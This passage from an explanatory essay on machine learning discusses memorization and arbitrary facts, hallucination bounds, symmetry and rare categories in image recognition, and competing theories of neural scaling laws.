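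### What structure saves

Many facts are easier to predict than birthdays. In the invented biographies, everyone worked at their employer's headquarters, so the employer determined the city. If each person had worked in one of 200 cities chosen at random, the cities of ten million people would have taken another 76 million bits, whereas a table of the 263 employers and their cities takes about 2,000 bits.

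Most real facts are only partly predictable. The year in which someone left school might narrow their year of birth from 80 possibilities to two or three, which saves about 5 bits, but it doesn't help predict the day of the year, which still takes 8.5 bits to specify. Li gives the example of the year in which an institution was founded. If we know only that it lies between 1500 and 2025, specifying it takes about 9 bits. Recent years are more likely, so a better code would use slightly fewer bits, but most would still be needed.

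General categories shorten a description the most. Suppose an encyclopedia covers 6,000 species of mammal and 50 properties that all mammals share. A plain list of these facts would need 300,000 entries, but they all follow from 6,000 statements that a species is a mammal and 50 statements about mammals. Whether world knowledge is "mostly exceptions" therefore depends on whether one counts cases or bits, as with the addition table with 500 mistakes. Most true statements follow from others, but a good description leaves those out, so it consists largely of facts that no rule predicts, such as which species lives on which island.

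Li found evidence that model developers have not learned to compress such facts. Li tested models on 1,400 questions, in seven levels of obscurity, about facts such as founding years and the research fields of little-known scientists. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. On general benchmarks, by contrast, the number of parameters needed for a given score has halved about every three and a half months.

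This is what we would expect if skills can be compressed and arbitrary facts can't. But Li chose the questions to be unpredictable and dropped any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. Dropping those questions strengthens the link between model size and accuracy. The test shows that there are many incompressible facts, but it doesn't show that they make up most of what people know.

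### Cyc

Common sense should have more structure than founding years. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project to write it down by hand in formal logic. One of its rules is that people stop buying things once they die. A single rule like this covers billions of people, so Cyc was never just a list of separate facts.

*Natural Language Processing* (2012), a survey, reports that the work had taken 600 person-years in its first 17 years, and that Lenat hoped public contributions would bring the total to 10 million statements within another year. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the collection as vast after four decades, but says its size is hard to establish because it is proprietary. Ten million statements at 50 bits each would take about 60 megabytes, so storage was never the obstacle.

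The project continues, but its approach did not spread through AI research. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) points out that commercially successful knowledge databases, such as Google's, mostly record relationships between real people, places and things, and leave out common sense.

Cyc's long history is only weak evidence that common sense has a long tail of rules. Critics quoted in *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) complained that nobody had systematically described and evaluated the system. Without a record of how Cyc's performance changed as its collection of statements grew, we can't tell whether it needed more statements, a different way of writing them, or better methods for reasoning with them.

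### Why a learner has to store single examples

A learner that gets its knowledge from examples also can't predict which rare cases will come up again. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed that this can force it to memorize even examples that look useless.

Suppose a learner has to label photographs of birds. Half of all photographs come from 500 types of scene that each account for one photograph in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 types that each account for one in a million. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, about 184 of the one-in-a-thousand types and 500 of the one-in-a-million types will appear exactly once. Remembering the labels of those 184 helps with 18.4 percent of future photographs, while remembering the other 500 helps with only 0.05 percent. But the learner has seen each of these types only once, so it can't tell which are more common and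 has to memorize all 684 to get the benefit of the 184.

Feldman's theorem, in its simplest form, gives the cost of not doing so:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a type, and E is the average over types. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once in the sample. In the bird example it is 0.27/n. For 50,000 examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, it is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their type. If there are ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error rate is 15 percent, and a learner that guesses on those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

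Not memorizing adds almost no error if no types have frequencies near 1/n, because almost everything seen once is then too rare to matter. It also adds no error if the learner can work out the label from other examples. In a table of modular addition, for instance, the rule already gives the answer for a pair that appears only once. The theorem therefore shows what a learner must do if it has no rule that covers the rare cases, but it can't show that a task lacks a short rule.

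Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard collections of labelled images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the images. They counted an image as memorized to the extent that networks trained on it labelled it correctly more often than networks trained without it.

In ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3 out of a maximum of 1. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost by removing the same number at random. But for 1,298 test images, or 2.6 percent of the test set, accuracy depended substantially on exactly one memorized training image.

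Some of these links are artefacts. The strongest almost always joined near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 percent of the links were weaker, and most of those joined similar-looking images from different series. In a smaller collection, CIFAR-100, removing the training images involved in such links lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, with nearly all of the loss on the test images linked to them, as the theory predicts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare items can also help a learner handle new combinations of them.

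### Facts that appear once

Facts that appear only once in a language model's training text set a minimum on its error rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) for "arbitrary facts", whose answers are random and independent of each other. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20 percent of the birthdays that come up next will be new to the model, and it can only guess them.

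The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

error ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of examples, and W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, that is, how far its probabilities differ from the actual frequencies at one particular threshold. With s = 20 percent, ten million examples and perfect calibration, the model must make errors at least 15 percent of the time. With a billion examples, the minimum is 19 percent. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger network can't escape the bound.

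A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, outputs "I don't know" for everything else, and never makes an error. It is badly calibrated in their sense because it doesn't reproduce the distribution of its training text. The bound therefore applies to models that have only learned to predict text, and developers can reduce the errors with further training.

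*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the theory, found no such statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training text, or on systematic facts such as sums. A model can still get a sum wrong, but not because its training text lacked the answer.

### Removing what a network has memorized

If networks hold both lists and procedures, it might be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this using *curvature*, which measures how sharply a network's error rises when its weights move in a particular direction.

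For a single memorized passage, some directions in a model's weights are very sharp, because a small change along them ruins the recitation. But each passage depends on its own directions, so these looked almost flat when Merullo and colleagues averaged over a large amount of text. Directions that many inputs use stayed sharp. The researchers therefore split the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model into components, ranked them by average curvature, and deleted the flattest ones from three of its 32 layers.

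| Ability | Performance kept after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 percent on the chief executives of companies but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. This suggests that the model stores common facts in more widely shared components, or stores them more robustly.

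Arithmetic has a short rule, but the deletion damaged it more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found would explain this, since each heuristic works for only some sums. But Merullo and colleagues caution that flat directions could also contain precise machinery, such as the helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Either way, the deletion test measures how widely a network shares its components, which is a poor guide to whether the task has a short description.

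The same method also worked on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10 percent of its images. Deleting the flat components reduced the share of these images given their false labels from 82 to 3.5 percent and raised accuracy on new images from 67 to 72 percent. Most of what the deletion removed here was noise added on purpose, whereas a real dataset also contains rare examples worth remembering, so the result doesn't contradict Feldman.

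### Looking things up

When its input included the source text, the edited model answered questions almost as well as before. *Retrieval* uses this idea. A program fetches text from a database or search engine and adds it to the model's input, so the network only needs to be able to find and read the answer.

Retrieval doesn't shorten the list. Ten million birthdays still take 85 million bits, and the system also needs an index of names and a program to search it. But a database stores them much more efficiently. A network that stores 2 bits in each 16-bit parameter uses eight times as much memory as the dates require. It may also have to be trained on a fact hundreds of times, while a database needs only one entry, which an editor can correct without retraining the network. Li cites research that found retrieval succeeds on obscure facts that models fail to recall.

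Looking facts up works best when the question indicates what to look up. A question about someone's birthday contains their name, but nothing obvious in the task of forecasting a shop's sales would lead a program to look up whether customers stop buying when they die. Knowledge of that kind has to be in the network already, or in rules that the program always applies.

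## Recognising objects in images: symmetry and rare categories

A program has to identify the species of a bird in a photograph before it can look the bird up. The species' name is arbitrary, like a birthday, but getting from the pixels to the species partly follows rules. The simplest rule is that a heron is still a heron whether it appears on the left or the right of the picture.

### One filter for the whole picture

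Image-recognition networks start by detecting small patterns such as edges. They do this with *filters*, which are small grids of weights. A filter multiplies the brightness of each pixel under it by the weight in the same place, then adds up the results. This one detects vertical edges:

```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

On a patch of even brightness, the total is 0. If the left column is dark (0) and the right column is bright (1), the total is 3.

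A *convolutional network* applies the same filter at every point of the image, which is called *weight sharing*. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, a shared filter has 9 weights, while separate filters at every point would have 224 × 224 × 9 = 451,584. Training might still give all the separate filters the same nine weights, and their description would then be almost as short, since it would need only those weights and an instruction to repeat them. But each separate filter could learn only from the part of the image it covers, so weight sharing also reduces the number of training examples needed.

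If the picture moves five pixels to the right, the filter's outputs also move five pixels to the right. This property is called *equivariance*:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the image, g is a transformation such as a shift, and f is the function the network computes. The final label should instead be *invariant*, meaning that f(g·x) = f(x), because a heron is still a heron wherever it appears in the image.

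The symmetries of photographs are only approximate, unlike the symmetry of modular addition. Shifting a photograph of a heron can push part of the bird out of the frame, and turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. When the heron itself turns round, it shows feathers that were hidden in the first photograph, and no rule for rearranging that photograph's pixels can produce them.

### Families of detectors

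Convolution builds in only shift symmetry. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, had learned other symmetries. Ten of its neurons detect curves, each at a different angle, so rotating the image by a tenth of a turn should move the activity from each neuron to the next. Researchers tested this by rotating images that activated one of the neurons, and found that it roughly holds.

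Other families detect the same pattern in different colours or at different sizes. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs more common, such as one detector for dogs' snouts pointing left and another for snouts pointing right. This is probably because people usually photograph animals the right way up, but the animals can face either way.

The connections between neurons follow the same symmetries. One pattern of connections combines small curves into a small circle, and a similar pattern in a later layer combines large curves into a large circle. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function pasted many times into a computer program, where anyone who recognises the copies has to understand the function only once.

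The copies aren't perfect. Some families lack a member, and some neurons are connected slightly differently from the rest of their family, so a full description would have to list these exceptions, as it would for Othello-GPT. Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It learned many of the same kinds of detector, including ones for curves and fur direction. It classified images very badly, which they attribute to making no effort to tune it.

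### Building symmetry in or learning it

Vision transformers have less built-in symmetry than convolutional networks, but they classify images at least as well when trained on enough data with suitable *augmentation* (adding shifted, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the examples). Built-in symmetry is therefore not necessary for good results, but it could still reduce the data or compute needed for training.

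The most careful test of this used simulated physics instead of photographs. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of transformer to predict how solid objects would move and collide, one with the symmetries of three-dimensional space (shifts, rotations and reflections) built in and one without. With limited data, the symmetric networks did better, but augmentation closed the gap if the ordinary networks trained for long enough. With practically unlimited data, the symmetric networks did better at every amount of computation tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and their advantage did not shrink as computation increased.

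There are two reasons not to apply this directly to images. The simulation had exact symmetries, whereas those of photographs are only approximate. Brehmer and colleagues also counted operations rather than hours, and they note that training time can differ by as much as a factor of ten between two networks with the same count.

Larger vision networks don't reliably learn more symmetry. On one measure in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), equivariance fell as networks grew in two families and showed no consistent trend in a third. Augmentation doesn't guarantee symmetry either. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) tested networks on images in which each object had been enlarged or shrunk separately. Training on such images helped, but the networks' outlines of the objects still didn't scale as consistently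 as they should, even when training also penalised the inconsistency.

A few lines of code can state a symmetry exactly, while a network trained on examples seems to learn it only approximately. But encoding the symmetry exactly doesn't help a network tell a heron from an egret.

### Most categories are rare

Suppose a collection of a million images covers 10,000 categories, and the number of images in a category is proportional to 1/rank. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 is 9.788, so the category of rank r has

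1,000,000 / (9.788 × r) ≈ 102,170 / r

images. This is below 100 when r is greater than 1,021. The other 8,979 categories, or 90 percent of the total, therefore have fewer than 100 images each, and the rarest has about ten. Together, these 8,979 categories account for only 23 percent of the images.

In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) found long tails in photographs of birds from the eBird website, in a survey of street trees in Pasadena, and in records of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The number of photographs per bird species falls more slowly than 1/rank among the common species and faster among the rare ones.

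To measure how accuracy depends on the number of training photographs, Van Horn and Perona took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on birds. It identified the species in 71.5 percent of new photographs when trained on 100 photographs of each of 1,000 species, and in 33.2 percent when trained on ten of each. In general, training on a tenth as many photographs at least doubled the error rate. They estimate that birdwatchers would need about 100 years to collect 10,000 photographs of each of the top 2,000 species.

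Extra photographs of common birds hardly helped networks recognise rare ones. When ten of the 1,000 species had 10,000 photographs each and the rest still had ten, accuracy reached 94.7 percent on the ten common species but rose only from 33.2 to 34.8 percent on the others. Van Horn and Perona concluded that networks transfer almost nothing from common categories to rare ones.

### Ten times as many pictures for each step

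Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in models trained on pictures and captions from the web. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of 34 models, including only pictures where the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program detected it. Ten of these were CLIP models, which can label a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best. Their accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency, so going from 100 to 1,000 pictures improved accuracy by about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

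Where the straight line holds, improving accuracy on every concept by a fixed amount takes ten times as much data, and improving it by the same amount again takes a hundred times the original amount. The line can't continue for ever, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

Rare concepts might be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small snakes. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend in models trained on artificial pictures with a different mix of concepts, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it. The trend also held after they removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures.

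They then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap seemed smaller for larger models. Naming a rare snake partly requires knowing an obscure fact, and larger language models also did better in Li's 2026 test of such facts. Larger models may therefore do better on rare categories mainly because they can store more of them.

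### Small patches in any order

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network that is a bag of heuristics by design. The network, BagNet, processes patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 percent of the picture. It calculates how strongly each patch supports each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then averages these scores over all the patches and ranks the categories by their average. A patch's position in the picture makes no difference. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, a picture of five loose wheels contains more evidence of a bicycle than a picture of a bicycle does.

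The correct category was among BagNet's top five guesses for 87.6 percent of images. VGG-16, a standard network that can use the whole picture, scored 90.1 percent. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet scored 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet, a network from 2012.

Its mistakes show what it missed:

- It often recognised a tench, a large freshwater fish, by human fingers against a green background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.
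- It recognised book covers by their lettering, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites that had text on them.
- It labelled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber.

Fingers help identify a tench in ImageNet, where many photos show someone holding the fish, but they would not help identify one in a pond. BagNet's success therefore shows that ImageNet's labels depend little on how an object's parts fit together, but not that objects in general can be recognised without that information. ImageNet also has similar numbers of images in each category, so the result is not evidence about rare categories.

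Ordinary networks resemble BagNet in some ways. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled the shapes in pictures but kept the textures, VGG-16's score fell only to 79.4 percent, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), people rely most on shape and easily recognise line drawings, while standard convolutional networks are bad at recognising sketches. Brendel and Bethge suggest that networks had improved mostly through better-tuned local features rather than a different strategy. But they also found that in deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of a picture had more effect on each other's contributions to the classification, so those networks were less like BagNet.

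### Parts that categories share

BagNet ignores how parts fit together, but all 1,000 of its categories use the same 2,048 features, so a new category adds only 2,048 weights. InceptionV1 also reuses features, but it combines them in a definite arrangement. For example, it builds circle detectors from curve detectors, and a circle detector can help to recognise wheels, cups and eyes. It also combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads into one detector for both.

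Shared features could make the entry for each category very short. Suppose 20 features, chosen from a library of 2,048, were enough to identify a category. Listing them would take about 159 bits per category, so 10,000 categories would take about 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes. Van Horn and Perona estimate that there are tens of millions of object categories. Ten million would take about 200 megabytes, plus the library and the names. The description would still be mostly a list, but much shorter than if every category needed its own detectors. Real categories may need more than 20 features, and similar species probably need finer ones that few other categories share.

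The bird experiments contain evidence of this sharing, despite the conclusion that networks transfer almost nothing. In one set, Van Horn and Perona gave the network ten photographs of each of 900 rare species and varied the number of photographs of each of 100 common species. They measured its accuracy on the rare species twice, first with all 1,000 species as possible answers and then with only the 900 rare ones.

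| Photographs of each common species | Accuracy on rare species, all answers allowed | Accuracy on rare species, only rare answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| 1,000 | 38.6% | 50.9% |

Photographs of common birds made the network much better at telling rare birds apart, but it lost most of that benefit by mislabelling rare birds as common species. That bias is reasonable in one way, because common species made up 92 percent of the training photographs in the last row. It would improve accuracy on the pictures birdwatchers take, but it lowered accuracy here because the test had the same number of photographs of each species.

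Training on rare species also improved recognition of common ones. A network trained on 100 photographs of each of ten species distinguished those ten with 74 percent accuracy. Adding photographs of 990 other species to the training raised accuracy on the original ten to 85.6 percent. The benefit disappeared when the common species had more than about ten times as many photographs in total as the rare ones.

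A network can therefore represent a rare category mostly with parts it has learned from other categories, but it still has to learn which combination of parts goes with which name. To learn that, it needs examples of the category, or at least a description. This would explain how accuracy can depend so strongly on a concept's frequency even in networks that reuse most of what they learn across concepts.

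### Coffee mugs and neon signs

In late 2026, the best models still made mistakes on pictures of ordinary things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models each answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. But when passing a group required answering all four variants correctly four times each, these five models passed an average of only 85.8 percent of the groups.

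A model with an independent 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get 16 in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated on particular questions, as they would be if the models had specific gaps and not just occasional lapses.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31 percent of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23 percent to miscounting objects. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions, so the models went wrong on these at least about twice as often as on the text-only questions. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

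These figures partly reflect how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had failed it at least once. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8 percent on a single attempt at the original questions, below the best models' scores on the full set.

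Mugs and neon signs are common, so a longer list of categories would not prevent these mistakes. The exam also avoids specialist knowledge, so it can't measure how well the models recognise rare species. The procedure for counting mugs is short, since the model only has to check each one in turn for steam, but it depends on finding every mug and keeping track of where each one is. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A likely reason is that a model can't correct its count by reasoning if it failed to detect one of the mugs.

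## Language-model loss curves: discrete skills or a smooth surface

The image models that Udandarao and colleagues tested improved by about the same amount each time the number of pictures of a concept grew tenfold. Language models improve just as steadily with size. Researchers have used the shape of that improvement to develop several theories about whether the models are learning a long list of separate skills or one smooth function.

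The curves plot the *loss*, which is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits per token that it takes to encode the text with the model's help, or the second term of a two-part code. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out the embeddings) and fitted two power laws:

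- loss ∝ N^−0.076, when the number of parameters N is the bottleneck
- loss ∝ D^−0.095, when the number of training tokens D is the bottleneck

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Later fits have replaced these figures, but the two best-known theories were developed with them in mind.

### Skills in order of use

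Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in *quanta*, discrete skills or pieces of knowledge that it either learns fully or does not learn. One quantum might be a fact and another a procedure for addition. The power law follows in a few steps:

1. Rank the quanta by how often prediction needs them, and suppose that the frequency of quantum k is p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.
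2. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens that need it, and that each token needs only one.
3. A well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first. After n quanta, its loss is a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).
4. That sum is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss above a falls as n^−α.
5. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is α.
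6. If a network needs to see τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last one it learns from D examples satisfies D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

With α = 1, for example, doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta and halves the excess loss. Doubling the data gives only 1.41 times as many quanta, because the next ones are rarer and take more text to appear.

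Michaud and colleagues name a model by Marcus Hutter as the closest earlier work. In Hutter's model, a learner acquires a feature after seeing it once, as it might learn a rare fact. If the features follow a power law, so does the expected error, but single runs vary a lot because seeing one example by chance can determine whether the learner acquires a feature. Requiring many examples of each quantum makes the curve steadier. Hutter's model covers scaling with data but not with parameters.

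### A surface cut into pieces

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, get a power law without any list. Suppose the target is a smooth function on a square with sides of length 1. Cut the square into small squares of side s, and fit a tilted plane to the function in each. The gap between plane and function is then at most proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. In d dimensions there are N = s^−d pieces, which gives

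squared error ∝ N^(−4/d)

A common type of neural network computes functions made of flat pieces like these. Sharma and Kaplan assume that the number of pieces a network can adjust independently is proportional to its number of parameters. The loss for predicting probabilities has the same exponent because, near the right answer, it also grows with the square of the error.

A passage of text has far too many dimensions for this to work directly. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that the network first maps its input onto a *data manifold*, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions that keeps only what matters for the prediction. They estimate the manifold's dimension from distances between the network's internal activations for different inputs. An activation's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest if the activations lie along a line, but only 1.3 percent farther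 if they fill 53 dimensions.

They tested the formula on artificial targets by training networks to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 19 input features. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α, where α is now the measured exponent for parameters.

An exponent of 0.076 gives a dimension of d = 4/0.076, or about 53. Halving the side of every piece would then take 2⁵³ times as many parameters, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. The largest model of Kaplan and colleagues is two million times the size of the smallest, which would shorten the sides by only about a quarter. According to Sharma and Kaplan, the curves stay smooth over such a long range because the models' resolution barely changes.

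### Testing the exponents

The quanta model doesn't match the 2020 figures. If α, the exponent for parameters, is 0.076, the exponent for data should be 0.076/1.076, or 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. The gap is modest in practice, since ten times the data would cut the loss by 15 percent with the predicted exponent and 20 percent with the measured one. The bigger problem is that in the model, loss must fall more slowly with data than with parameters, because α/(α+1) is always smaller than α, and in these figures it falls faster.

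The manifold account is compatible with the language-model data, but partly because it sets only a lower bound on the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension of language models' activations as at least 90, whereas α = 4/d would give 53. Their theory claims only that α ≥ 4/d, because a function with special structure can be easier to approximate than a typical one. For example, if a task splits into independent parts, a network can learn each part separately, and only the part with the most dimensions sets the exponent. The theory therefore allows a dimension of 90 or anything larger, and only a measurement well below 53 would have counted against it.

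Both tests also depend on how the curve was fitted. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, but the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues don't include one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on the same text, with and without a floor. Including one nearly doubled the exponent and cut the squared error almost tenfold.

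That matters a lot for inferring the target's structure from the curve. The table below shows what each theory implies for the 2020 exponent, for an exponent twice as large, and for the 0.34 that the developers of the language model Chinchilla obtained in 2022 using a formula with a loss floor.

| Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data in the quanta model | Quanta needed for 90% of uses | Dimension 4/α |
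|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 0.071 | 8 trillion | 53 |
| 0.152 | 0.132 | 2 million | 26 |
| 0.34 | 0.254 | 500 | 12 |

A list of 500 skills would be a fairly short description, and a list of 8 trillion an extremely long one. The two measured exponents, 0.076 and 0.34, come from different texts, formulas and ways of counting parameters, so the floor does not account for the whole gap between them. But the estimated length of the tail changes so much with the fit that no conclusion about it is safe.

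The floor doesn't settle the quanta model's other problem either. The Chinchilla developers reported an exponent of 0.28 for data, close to the predicted 0.25. But a later reanalysis of the same experiments gave 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, so the data exponent is again the larger of the two, contrary to the model's prediction. One likely reason, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, is that parameters and data limit the number of quanta separately in their model, whereas real networks learn more from the same data when they are larger.

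The figure of 53 is at most a lower limit on the dimension of a surface that may not exist, and adding a floor to the formula reduces the limit to about 12 or 26. It doesn't mean that 53 variables are enough to describe English. A smooth surface wouldn't be a short description either, because the number of parameters that a typical smooth function needs grows exponentially with its dimension. If the function had a short formula, the loss could fall much faster than 4/d, so one would expect a loss that falls at that rate if the target were smooth but had no short formula.

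### Looking for the jumps

The quanta model predicts that the smooth curve is made of many sudden improvements, a prediction that the average loss can't test. Michaud and colleagues first checked that this can happen, using an artificial task called *multitask sparse parity*, which consists of 500 small problems. Each input has 100 task bits and 500 control bits, and the one control bit that is on selects the problem. The answer to each problem is 1 if an odd number of three particular task bits are 1, and the network isn't told which three.

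They set the frequency of problem k proportional to k^−1.4, so the most common problem made up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Average loss fell roughly as a power law in both parameters and data. On a single problem, though, the networks did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size or amount of data, and solved it with slightly more. The curves for parameters were noisier than those for data, perhaps because a small network's random starting weights influence which problems it learns.

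This shows that quanta can produce a smooth curve when the task is made of quanta. For real text, Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind of token *monogenic*, since a single quantum would account for it, and the second kind *polygenic*.

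If most tokens are polygenic, the hypothesis becomes hard to test, because any gradual curve could come from several quanta arriving one after another or from a smooth process. The abrupt curves are not decisive either, because each size had only one training run and some of the drops could be noise.

Michaud and colleagues used gradients to search for the quanta themselves. The gradient for a token shows how each weight would have to change to improve the prediction of that token, so two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same mechanism. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense, such as one consisting of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

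The theory also predicts that group size should fall with rank as a power law, with a slope of −1.08 given the measured exponent α of 0.083. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The prediction is within that margin, but so is a slope of −1.44, which would mean an α about five times as large and a far lighter tail. The sample also contained only tokens that a very small model already gets right, so it provides little evidence about the rare skills that separate large models from small ones.

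Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They suggest that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than a great many hidden jumps. They also doubt the derivation's assumption that quanta are independent of one another.

### Clusters that join up

The discrete-skills and smooth-surface pictures may be closely related. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both from *percolation theory*, the mathematics of how randomly placed connections join into clusters.

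Brill models every possible input as a point on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same function gives the right output for both. A network can learn a connected cluster as a single subtask, but can only memorize an isolated point. Brill assumes that a random fraction p of neighbouring pairs are connected.

The outcome depends on whether clusters die out as one follows their connections. In a grid with 100 dimensions, each point has 200 neighbours, so a path that reaches a point from one neighbour can continue to 199 others. If p is below 1/199, each point leads to fewer than one new point on average, and every cluster stays finite. If p is above 1/199, a single cluster can spread through the whole grid.

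- At the threshold, the clusters follow a power law in size. They are the quanta, ranked by how much of the data they contain.
- Well above it, one giant cluster contains most of the data. The task is then a single function on a single surface, as in the account of Sharma and Kaplan.

Even at the threshold, each cluster has its own shape with about four dimensions, and a network has to approximate a function on it piece by piece. A quantum is therefore a small surface, and whether learning it looks sudden depends on how quickly the network can fit it.

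Brill thinks that real datasets sit near the threshold because people select them. Data far below it look random, with nothing to generalise, and data far above it depend on so many dimensions at once that learning is hopelessly slow. This argument is a reason to expect such datasets, but nobody has yet found the clusters in a real one. Brill's experiments matched the formulas, but they used simulated clusters and a program that was given the true map of each cluster and copied the answer of the nearest known point.

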